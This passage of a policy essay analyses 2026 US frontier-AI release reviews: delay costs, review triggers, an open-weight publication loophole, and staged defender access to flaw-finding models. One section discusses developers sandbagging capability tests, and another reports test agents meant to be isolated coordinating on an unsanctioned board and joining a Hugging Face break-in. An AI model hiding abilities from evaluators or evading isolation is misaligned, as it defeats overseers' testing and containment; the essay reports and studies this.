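A selective delay moves customers from one company to another. If it lasts as long as the developer's lead, the model has already been overtaken when it is released, and the developer loses the lead's full value. The two holds of June and July were selective, though they partly offset each other. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, according to a post by Altman quoted by the Center for American Progress, so its 13-day wait was a real delay rather than cautious scheduling. Fable 5 returned on 1 July and had eight days on the market before GPT-5.6 became generally available. Republic World's *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 for Everyone After US Delayed Release* reported that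 Elon Musk had by then announced that his company's Grok 4.5 would also become public. The hold on GPT-5.6 used up nearly two weeks of whatever lead OpenAI had over Grok 4.5.

Selective delay also gives officials something to bargain with. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warned that a government able to hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions. In the example, a company facing a month's delay that its rivals will escape would accept any demand that costs it less than 31% of the model's margin. Officials have much less to offer in return for a concession if the law sets the same wait for everyone and they cannot shorten it.

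### Fixed costs and small firms

The usual objection to licensing is that only large companies can afford it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on them. Much of the cost of such experiments is the same for small companies as for large ones. If testing, secure facilities and lawyers cost $20 million (an invented figure), they add 2% to a $1 billion training budget and 40% to a $50 million one.

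The companies that went through review in 2026 had staff and computing power to spare for it. Ball pointed out that most employees of AI developers have no security clearance, which matters when the government classifies the details of its tests. A startup might have to hire cleared staff just to learn what the government wants.

But the order leaves most small firms unaffected. Sacks secured agreement that it would apply only to advanced models, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote that a developer whose models are only as good as the Chinese ones could do pretty much whatever it wanted. Such a company may even gain from the review, because it competes with the leaders' older models for longer.

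The barrier is higher for a company that is about to catch up with the leaders. It would face these costs for the first time just as it became a serious competitor, with no experience of the process and no officials who know it. This effect has been argued but has not been shown. The smaller labs that complained in 2026 objected to secret criteria and possible favouritism, which are real disadvantages, but they did not report giving up a model because of the cost of review.

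### Investors

An unpredictable delay can deter investment even if it is short on average. In the example, a certain wait of 13 days costs 15% of a model's margin, and a one-in-five chance of a three-month wait costs 14% on average. An investor can plan for the certain wait, but with the uncertain one, one model in five loses most of its margin and nobody knows in advance which. De Mooy (2026) noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have for decades published unclassified thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Similar thresholds for AI would remove much of the uncertainty without shortening the review.

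The evidence that investors pulled back is thin. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the June restrictions were "hugely bearish" and predicted that they would put pressure on valuations. At about the same time, OpenAI was considering whether to postpone its stock market listing to 2027, according to Financial Express' *Trump admin asks OpenAI to ‘stagger’ GPT 5.6 release*. The reported reason was that advisers doubted the company could get a $1 trillion valuation sooner, and the report doesn't connect the possible delay to the government's request.

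Ball's point about data centres is a strong objection to a permanent list of approved customers but a much weaker one to a wait of a few weeks, since a data centre runs for years and can serve older models in the meantime. Mowshowitz agreed with most of Ball's account but expected the White House to allow the releases after some delay, because refusing would be too painful. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by 9 July. But Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, so Ball's worry about a small set of permitted customers came true for the most capable version.

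### Foreign customers

Foreign customers have more reason than American ones to look for other suppliers, because the June export controls formally applied only to them. Financial Express reported that by late June the United States and India were discussing access to advanced models.

The different treatment continued after the controls ended. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (carried in Greek by Enikos as *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*). An official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to extend access at home and abroad.

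Mowshowitz predicted in May that a permission system would give other countries more reason not to depend on American models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could let Chinese companies win the competition for foreign sales. Writing from India, Reddy examined in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* what the American system means for "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to use AI without another government's consent.

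It is hard to show that customers have switched. Chinese models rose on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, in the weeks around the restrictions, but Axios attributed the rise to customers trying to spend less. China may be no more dependable as a supplier. Republic World mentioned reports that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A foreign bank that wants guaranteed access might therefore choose an open-weight model it can run itself, even if that model is less capable.

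### Customers and the public

During a waiting period, customers go without whatever the new model would have let them do. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, called this a "new dependency risk" for companies that rely on frontier models but do not build them. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, OpenAI said that a process like the one for GPT-5.6 keeps tools from developers, businesses, security specialists and foreign partners. Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". When officials choose who gets access first, large and well-connected firms may be able to use a model weeks before their smaller competitors.

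The length of these delays is known, but not how much they harm the public. Most customers could still use a slightly older model, which limits the harm from a short wait. A withdrawal is more disruptive than a late release because people already rely on the product. Transformer objected to the Fable 5 order partly for this reason. Financial Express reported that the government also hurt itself, because the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos when Anthropic shut the models down.

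During a delay, the developer can keep using the model for its own work, while outside researchers cannot examine it and competitors cannot buy it. As Mowshowitz observed, a hold slows releases but not internal development. The holds of 2026 added little to the gap between what developers and the public could use. Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the general public for nine weeks before it released Fable 5, largely by its own choice. A routine delay of several months would widen the gap more, especially if the developer used the model to help build the next one.

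### An incentive to score badly

If a high test score means a month's delay, a developer has a reason to score lower. A reader commented in May on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter that "now the labs themselves have a strong incentive to sandbag", meaning to underperform deliberately. A developer could do this without falsifying anything by submitting an early version of the model, giving it few tools, or spending little effort on finding the prompts that bring out its best work. It could also train the model to refuse the kinds of task that testers are likely to set, while leaving the ability intact for anyone who gets past the refusal.

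No company is known to have sandbagged a model's capability tests to avoid the 2026 review. OpenAI instead announced that it believed GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reported. Developers also want high scores because customers pay for capability, so sandbagging is less attractive on general coding tests than on a classified hacking test whose results no customer will see.

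The incentive to avoid review grows with the length of the wait and with the advantage a rival would gain from it. A short delay that applied equally to all developers would therefore weaken it. The incentive can also be useful, because a developer that removes a dangerous ability to avoid review has done what the government wanted. But it is difficult for testers to tell whether the ability has been removed or only hidden.

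### Why the cost may be lower

A review delays a release less if it runs at the same time as other work. Before a launch, a developer has to finish its own safety tests, prepare its servers and write documentation. Mowshowitz thought the first few weeks of a review were "mostly 'free'" for this reason, and added that many releases feel rushed anyway. If this work takes three weeks and a 30-day review starts on the same day, the review delays the release by nine days, and the loss in the example falls from 31% to about 10%. The order makes this overlap easier by letting a developer ask whether a model is covered while still building it.

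Mowshowitz also observed in May that CAISI's testing had not appreciably slowed releases. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving CAISI models since 2024 and still released new ones frequently. But CAISI's results carried no consequences then, so developers never had to wait for a favourable one. That experience may not carry over to the new process. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explained that the process shares testing among the National Security Agency, CISA and other security bodies and does not give CAISI the central role. The review of GPT-5.6, whose result did have consequences, took 13 days. Altman said GPT-6 Astra also took longer to release than OpenAI had hoped, but the company had paused some of its own work in August to add safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government's review added to the delay.

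Developers also lose time when something goes wrong. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks in the summer after models it was testing took part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The government held GPT-5.6 for about as long, but a pause in development can be more damaging because it may delay later models too. A release review would not necessarily have saved OpenAI the two weeks, because the breach happened during testing, before there was a release for officials to review.

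In late November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve security, a longer delay than the government had imposed on anyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the example, a six-week delay would cost 41% of a model's margin if rivals carried on as normal. Either Anthropic thought the danger justified a loss of that size, or it expected to lose much less. The decision does not prove that a compulsory six-week delay would be harmless, because a company that delays voluntarily can choose when the delay starts and ends. Anthropic also urged the federal government to pause AI training, which would presumably make its competitors wait as well.

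## Which models would need review

A waiting period burdens a developer only if its model has to wait. How much of AI development the rules burden therefore depends on the trigger, the condition that brings a model under review. Even a long wait burdens the industry as a whole fairly little if the trigger covers only three or four releases a year, but a short wait is a heavy burden if it applies to every routine update to a chatbot.

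Lawmakers and commentators have suggested five main triggers for review: the computing power that went into a model, its measured capability, its developer's spending, its inclusion on a short list of the leading companies' largest models, and whether it is more dangerous than models anyone can already download.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual threshold is 10^26. California legislators used that number in SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, and later limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. The Commerce Department used 10^26 again in a January 2025 export rule on the weights of closed models. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) reports that the department estimated fewer than five models in the world exceeded the threshold. The rule was part of a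 wider set that the Trump administration rescinded that May, before the set took full effect.

Officials can apply a compute threshold without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous, and compute predicts capability to some extent. Ball wrote in April, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, that Mythos was "right about on trend" for its size and computing power.

Training compute is still a loose proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, pointed out that no research had found models trained with more than 10^26 operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In September 2024, the month of the California veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding, a skill that matters for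 hacking. Such models also improve when they have more time to reason, which uses computing power after training that the threshold doesn't count.

The operations are also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the total should include the compute that generates artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that a developer has to repeat. If a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, it is unclear whether a model that uses that design and needs less compute should also be covered. A law could settle all of these questions, but developers could then design their models to avoid coverage under each rule. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass 10^26 operations, and officials use scarce expertise on products well behind the frontier.

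### Measured capability and the classified benchmark

A rule could instead cover any model that does well enough on a test of dangerous skills. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nate Moran, defines covered models by capability. Mowshowitz called this approach "tricky but in theory great" in *The Once and Future Fable 5*.

Which models would need review depends on the test. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the open letter against the Fable 5 directive, told Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that the available security tests "are not fantastic". He said that Mythos does significantly better than other models on some tests and only a little better on others. Officials could set a threshold that only Mythos reached if they chose a test where its lead is large, but where its lead is small, a slight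 change in the threshold could bring in several competitors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worried more about incentives. If finding a dangerous ability brings a model under regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for it. The developer would only have to do less research, not underperform on an official test. The public depends on that research for much of what it knows about these risks. Congress could reduce the problem by making the test compulsory for large developers, whatever they expect it to find.

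Executive Order 14409 also relies on measured capability, using a classified National Security Agency test. Developers can know that the test concerns hacking, so a model isn't covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Unless officials share more, developers cannot know the tasks, the passing score, or whether that score rises as the most advanced models improve.

The public hints about which models would need review don't quite agree. When Trump signed the order, Sacks told journalists that it was meant for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" such as Mythos, not for an incremental update such as Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Mowshowitz did not read the order that way, and thought Opus 4.8 was a substantial improvement at hacking anyway. The August framework reportedly covers "state-of-the-art" models, which could include one only slightly better than the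 last. Ball guessed that officials had classified the process to hide that they would not agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations, but nobody outside the process can check.

Hammond suggested that the National Security Agency build a private test and open a portal where anyone could submit a model for scoring. The questions would stay secret, but if the agency also published the threshold score, a developer could check its model against it months before a launch. Developers might submit one version after another until a model fell just short of the threshold, so the agency would have to limit attempts.

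### Spending by the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred to regulate companies rather than models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than the technical properties of its models, and a high enough threshold exempts startups.

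They compared AI to banking rather than medicine. A drug on the shelf does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal controls fail, so the law regulates the bank. A widely used AI model is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on how well the developer keeps watching for jailbreaks and other attacks.

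The Frontier Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, takes a partly similar approach. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. An early critic accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI but called it awful because a regulator could change the thresholds later. Congress could meet that objection by writing fixed thresholds into the statute, but it would then have to amend the statute as spending grows.

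A spending trigger has a bigger gap when it is used to decide which releases need review, because it picks out companies, and a company that spends $10 billion a year also releases small, cheap models that nobody considers dangerous. Without a further test, all of them would have to wait for review. Ball and Ramakrishnan had a wider purpose, to regulate how a company trains, secures and uses its models, and they did not propose that it seek permission for each release. Their trigger would also miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply.

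### A short list

Mowshowitz would have limited review to "the biggest models of the leading labs". This would probably burden the fewest developers, since Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. Startups could tell that they were exempt without consulting a lawyer.

But someone has to decide who is leading and what counts as biggest. A small model such as o1-mini can be more capable than a larger one. If officials write the list by hand, they can add a company they dislike or leave off one they favour, the kind of abuse Mowshowitz wanted formal procedures to prevent. If they use a formula, such as the five companies that spend most, the list becomes another spending trigger with the same gaps.

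### The open-weight floor

Ball's essay of 4 May, *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, suggested exempting from review any model no more dangerous than the best open-weight model. A reader of the essay quoted this rule as the "best open-weight model sets the absolute floor". The exemption can work alongside any of the other triggers.

There is a strong case for comparing a closed model with the available open-weight models before restricting it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that users can get round an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. Holding back a closed model does not stop an attacker who can download an open-weight one with the same abilities. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* applied this reasoning to the White House's veto in April. Six days before the Wall Street Journal reported that veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published its V4-Pro model for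 anyone to download. The restriction gained time if Mythos was ten times better than V4-Pro at finding software flaws, but it was mostly symbolic if Mythos was only one and a half times better. Nobody had yet published a direct comparison.

Officials would also have to decide what "no more dangerous" means. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* pointed out that weights alone are not enough to build and deploy a model on the scale of Mythos. The user also needs a great deal of computing power and a harness, the software that gives the model tools. A downloadable model that few attackers can afford to run may therefore be less dangerous than its test scores suggest. But a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, and no one can do that with a downloaded copy. The simplest fair comparison would test both models with the same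 tools and computing budget, then count the closed model's safeguards in its favour.

### How fast the floor rises

Suppose the best open-weight model always matches what the best closed model could do g months earlier. A closed model that sets a new record today then stays above the floor for g months, until an open-weight model matches it and any restriction on it lapses. A closed model that is m months behind the leader stays above the floor for only g - m months, and if m is at least g, it never needs review. The lag therefore limits both how long a restriction can last and how many developers it can reach.

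Two recent estimates of g differ by a factor of two. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A restriction on a model with the hacking ability Mythos had in April would lapse in October or November if the lag is six to seven months, but in July if it is three. A developer four months behind the leader would need review under the longer estimate but not the shorter one.

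Most of the difference probably comes from what they measured. Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on a broad range of tasks, while Epoch AI looked only at cyber ability. Developers of open-weight models can train on closed models' answers, a method called distillation, and Mowshowitz argued in May that this raises their scores on general benchmarks more than their real ability. The ability to carry out a long attack on a defended network is harder to copy this way. British and American government testers examined an earlier model, Kimi K3, in the summer and found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. However, a researcher had already used it to find new flaws in real software. Raschka also made his calculation seven weeks after Epoch AI, and one strong open-weight release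 can shorten the lag immediately. For a review concerned with hacking, Epoch AI's figure is the better guide.

The lag between open and closed models may not stay the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* said it had been about six months for several years. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* averaged 18 benchmarks and found an almost flat trend at just under five months. But SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that with each new generation of AI, open models took half as long to match the closed model that had started it. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because SemiAnalysis timed only how long open models took to match the first model in each generation, whereas Doubleword measured the gap every month. If the halving continued from six months, the lag would be three months in the next generation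 and six weeks in the one after. At that point, a 30-day review would use up most of the time in which holding back a model could make any difference.

A government could make the floor rise more slowly by counting only American open-weight models, the best of which Raschka placed about six months behind. But this would be hard to justify, because an attacker can download a Chinese model just as easily.

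### Publishing dangerous weights to escape review

The same reader who quoted Ball's proposal found a loophole in it. A company that cares only about profit and has just trained a model better at hacking than any other would have to wait for review before selling access. It could avoid the wait by publishing the weights. Its own model would then be the best open-weight model, so the product would no longer be above the floor and the company could start selling access at once. The public would be worse off than with no review, because the dangerous model would be permanently available to everyone.

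Companies don't usually give away their best product, so the reader listed four conditions, any one of which could make it worthwhile:

- The model runs well only on special chips that the company controls, so most customers still have to buy access from it.
- The delay would cost the company more than the sales it would lose to people running the free copy.
- The company owns a large stake in Nvidia, which sells the chips that everyone else would need.
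- The company takes an old, weak model, trains it to be good at hacking and nothing else, and publishes that instead.

The delay condition seems unlikely to hold for a short wait, though it could for an indefinite one. In the previous section's example, a month's delay costs a developer at most about 31% of a model's margin. A company that gave away the weights would probably lose more, since rivals could sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it. The old-model condition is the most worrying because the company gives up almost nothing, but it may be harder to meet than it looks. If Mowshowitz is right that the real danger lies in chaining many steps into a complete attack, an otherwise weak model may do well on narrow hacking tests and still be unable to carry out such an attack.

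Several changes could repair the rule. It could disregard any weights published by the company seeking the exemption or its affiliates, although a partner could publish them instead. It could require a closed model to be no more dangerous than open ones on a range of tests, including complete attacks, which would stop a specialized open model from exempting a much more capable general model. Or it could count an open-weight model towards the floor only after a fixed period, say 90 days. A company facing a 30-day review would then gain nothing by publishing, because the review would be quicker. But honest developers would also wait longer for their exemption. With a six-month lag, a restriction would lapse after nine months.

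Congress could also require review before anyone publishes weights that are more dangerous than the current floor. This would close the loophole for American companies but would not bind a company in China, and it would restrict the kind of publication with the best claim to First Amendment protection. The August framework instead reportedly leaves out open models, so an American developer that published the weights of a record-breaking model would avoid review even without Ball's exclusion.

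### Three invented models

Suppose the thresholds are 10^26 operations, $1 billion a year in spending, and a test that requires a model to break into a well-defended network without help. A leading company that spends $10 billion a year has trained a general model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and the model passes the test. A startup with $30 million has cheaply fine-tuned a downloadable model to specialize in hacking, and that model also passes. The startup sells access but doesn't publish the weights. A third company, which spends $2 billion a year, plans to publish the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. That model fails the test but is slightly better at hacking than any open-weight model so far.

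| Trigger | Leading general model | Small cyber specialist | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Review | No review, unless the count includes the model it started from | Review |
| Measured capability | Review | Review | No review |
| Developer's spending | Review | No review | Review |
| Short list | Review | No review | Review only if the developer is on the list |
| Open-weight floor alone | Review | Review | Review, and publication then raises the floor |

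All five cover the leading model. Only the capability test and the floor reliably cover the specialist, though an attacker might find it just as useful as the leading model. If the floor works as an exclusion on top of the capability test, which seems most sensible, the open-weight release needs no review because it does not meet the capability test.

Measured capability is therefore the best trigger for a review aimed at hacking, but officials have to learn that a model exists before they can test it, and a developer's spending can help them do that. Congress could require every company spending more than $1 billion to run the test on each new model, and require a smaller company to come forward only if it had good reason to think its model would meet the test's threshold. Most developers would then have nothing to do. The threshold would have to be published, because the startup in the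 example can't be expected to recognise that it has crossed a secret one.

### Harm before release

A trigger tied to release would not prevent harm that occurs before release. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Merely delaying a release under any of the five triggers would not have prevented this. Requiring more hacking tests before each release could increase the danger unless developers also had to isolate the systems they test.

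Ball and Ramakrishnan had described other cases a year earlier. A developer might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, or guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. Keeping a product off the market does not prevent either. While Fable 5 was off the market in June, the commentator Andrew Curran reported that a more capable version of Mythos had finished training (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4*).

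These cases are the best argument for a trigger based on the developer. Once a company spends enough to qualify, the law can set rules for its security, staff and test systems from the first day of training, without requiring it to get permission to release anything. Such a law would have applied to OpenAI in July whatever its release plans were. Whether it would have prevented the break-in depends on the rules for isolating test systems, whose content Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately left open.

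## Giving defenders access before the public

A review trigger determines which models have to wait, but the wait improves security only if defenders use the time. The strongest argument for holding back a model like Mythos is that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it the same day. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, distribute it and get people to install it. If everyone gets the model at the same time, attackers can exploit the flaw until the fix is installed.

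Even a fix can help attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't updated. This danger was already real when the White House took up the subject in May. Komaitis (2026), in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, described a recent Google disclosure of what appeared to be one of the first cases of hackers using AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw. Mowshowitz argued in *The Once and Future Fable 5* that defenders need a better model than the attackers, at least for a while, because having the same one still leaves them in a bad position.

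### How a delay becomes a head start

Staged release gives defenders the model first. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer gives the model to organisations that maintain widely used software.
2. They run it on their code, and people check whether each reported flaw is real and how serious it is.
3. Anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's software tells its maintainer privately. By convention, the maintainer has had 90 days before the finder publishes.
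4. The maintainer writes, tests and releases a patch.
5. Users install the patch.
6. The developer releases the model to the public.

The head start protects people only from flaws that reach the fifth step before the model reaches the sixth.

Project Glasswing was the first large trial of this approach. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and hired six security firms to check the results.

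Anthropic released Fable 5 before the repairs were finished. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it was withholding such models because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and that it would release them once it had such safeguards. Fable 5 came out 18 days later. The nine weeks since April had given defenders time to patch and Anthropic time to build safeguards, but only the safeguards determined the release date.

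### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By the time of that update, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October the company put the partners' total at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Repairs have gone much more slowly than these discoveries.

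The best public record covers open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from a later update of the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws (Mythos alone in May, all Claude models in November) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
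| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers released about three patches and received about 21 new reports a day. At that pace, a 30-day delay would allow about 100 repairs while more than 600 new reports arrived. A longer delay would produce more patches, but it could not clear the backlog because reports arrive faster than people can work through them.

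The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent more than half of the reports without outside checking, at some maintainers' request, and it may miss patches that maintainers release quietly. An outside check, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 421 patches on the dashboard but only 202 in the more detailed ledger behind it. Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that there was "something fishy about the data". Still, most of the reported flaws are unfixed in every version of the figures.

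Results were better where paid staff fixed their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

### Microsoft's backlog

Microsoft fell behind in fixing flaws in its software despite having the staff, the money and early access to Mythos. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of an internal meeting in mid-May. Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone, and a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. They were working towards 31 May, when they expected the rest of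 the world to have caught up with Mythos. When one engineer asked whether a release on 1 June would mean adversaries had Microsoft's bugs on 2 June, colleagues said yes.

The company dealt with critical and important flaws first. That is normal practice, but it is riskier when a model can chain several minor flaws into one serious attack.

The repairs continued long after the head start ended. TechTarget's *Over 600 CVEs* reports that Microsoft fixed an average of 103 flaws a month in 2025 and 628 in July 2026. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 fixes in September and more than 1,400 in October. Microsoft credits AI models in general for the volume, so Mythos might not have found all of these flaws in April. But nine weeks weren't enough to fix every flaw that AI could find in Microsoft's products.

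As far as anyone can tell, the disaster the engineers feared did not happen. By mid-October, the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used included only 26 Microsoft flaws for the year. Fable 5's safeguards may have helped, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Even so, a large number of unpatched flaws does not by itself prove that a release would be catastrophic.

A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Microsoft found that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update within two weeks of its release, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026). Companies often test patches before installing them because a bad one can break other software.

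### The PHP leak

Researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and told its developers on 1 August. A second team independently found the flaws later that month, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, had known of the underlying problem for two years but had not treated it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

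The developers released the fix on 21 October, 81 days after the first report, but the secret was out before then. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Just before the planned announcement, a security company allegedly published software containing the fixes, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). Cloudflare, a network security company, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions, according to its chief executive, quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

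London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline, but ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins after about three weeks. The worst known campaign compromised 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. An attacker has to adapt the method to each target. In tests described in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, frontier models did this within hours and open models failed. This is evidence that keeping the best models from attackers slows attacks, though Hacktron, a security company, expects the gap between frontier and open models to narrow.

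The case also supports public access, because researchers found the flaws with a model that was on sale to the public by the time they reported them. A head start for defenders could have done little for the 73% of PHP installations that ran versions the developers no longer supported. Some of those received fixes adapted for older versions, but many owners of old software never update it.

### How long the head start should last

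Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws nobody had fixed yet, so the real figure is longer. If finding and checking the flaw takes another two weeks, which is a guess, and half of users take two more to install the patch, the total is six weeks for a well-staffed company. Eight weeks would allow for some delays. The evidence supports a head start of about six to eight weeks for a model that finds flaws its predecessors could not, but it gives little support for an indefinite hold, because the remaining flaws would take years to fix.

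A head start is also useful only while the flaws stay secret. From January 2027, Anthropic will generally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, will move to 30 days in 2028. Both say that others are now more likely to find the same flaw independently. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected, in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". His objection is reasonable, because a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more people to fix the flaws.

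The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 end before any trusted partner has the model, so they do not give defenders this kind of head start. Software companies can make repairs in that time only if officials tell them what they find. The partners' later access, which has no set length, matters more for security.

Extra money for repairs might help more than extra time. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports. Ball reportedly proposed a larger effort in May, a public-private consortium to coordinate fixes and fund provably secure software. Such software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, which can rule out whole classes of flaws. Rewriting old programs this way would take far longer than any release delay, so coordinating fixes would have to come first.

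### The government's reason to keep flaws secret

Ball warned about what officials might do with the flaws under government control. A software company nearly always wants to fix its own products, but an intelligence agency sometimes wants a flaw left open so it can spy on or attack a foreign target. Ball pointed out that the US government has known of flaws in American companies' software without telling the companies. The government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding which flaws to disclose, and no other major cyber power is known to have one.

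Ball concluded that a panicked response to Mythos could give more control to the government, the only legitimate actor with a reason to want the world's software less secure. For example, Microsoft might use Mythos to find and fix a flaw that American spies were using. Ball wanted the government to have strong offensive abilities, but said he would happily accept losing such flaws in exchange for more secure software. He also argued that foreign governments may already be exploiting some of them.

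Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One wrote that lawmakers can insulate a public body from the president and the police, and cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos extensively. This is a fair defence of a testing institute, but it is weaker as a defence of the June order, which lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. That agency both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. Another reader thought future AI might help people design exotic weapons, and that private companies could not be left in charge of such abilities. Even if that reader is right, the state would still have to decide whether to report the software flaws it found.

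Raige suggested separating the responsibilities for testing a model, deciding on its release, granting early access and sending flaws to the people who can fix them. This would make it harder for an agency to delay a model to protect a flaw it was using. Leaving everything to the developer is also a problem, because a private company then decides who learns of a flaw first. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* described Glasswing as an attempt at a private version of the government's disclosure process.

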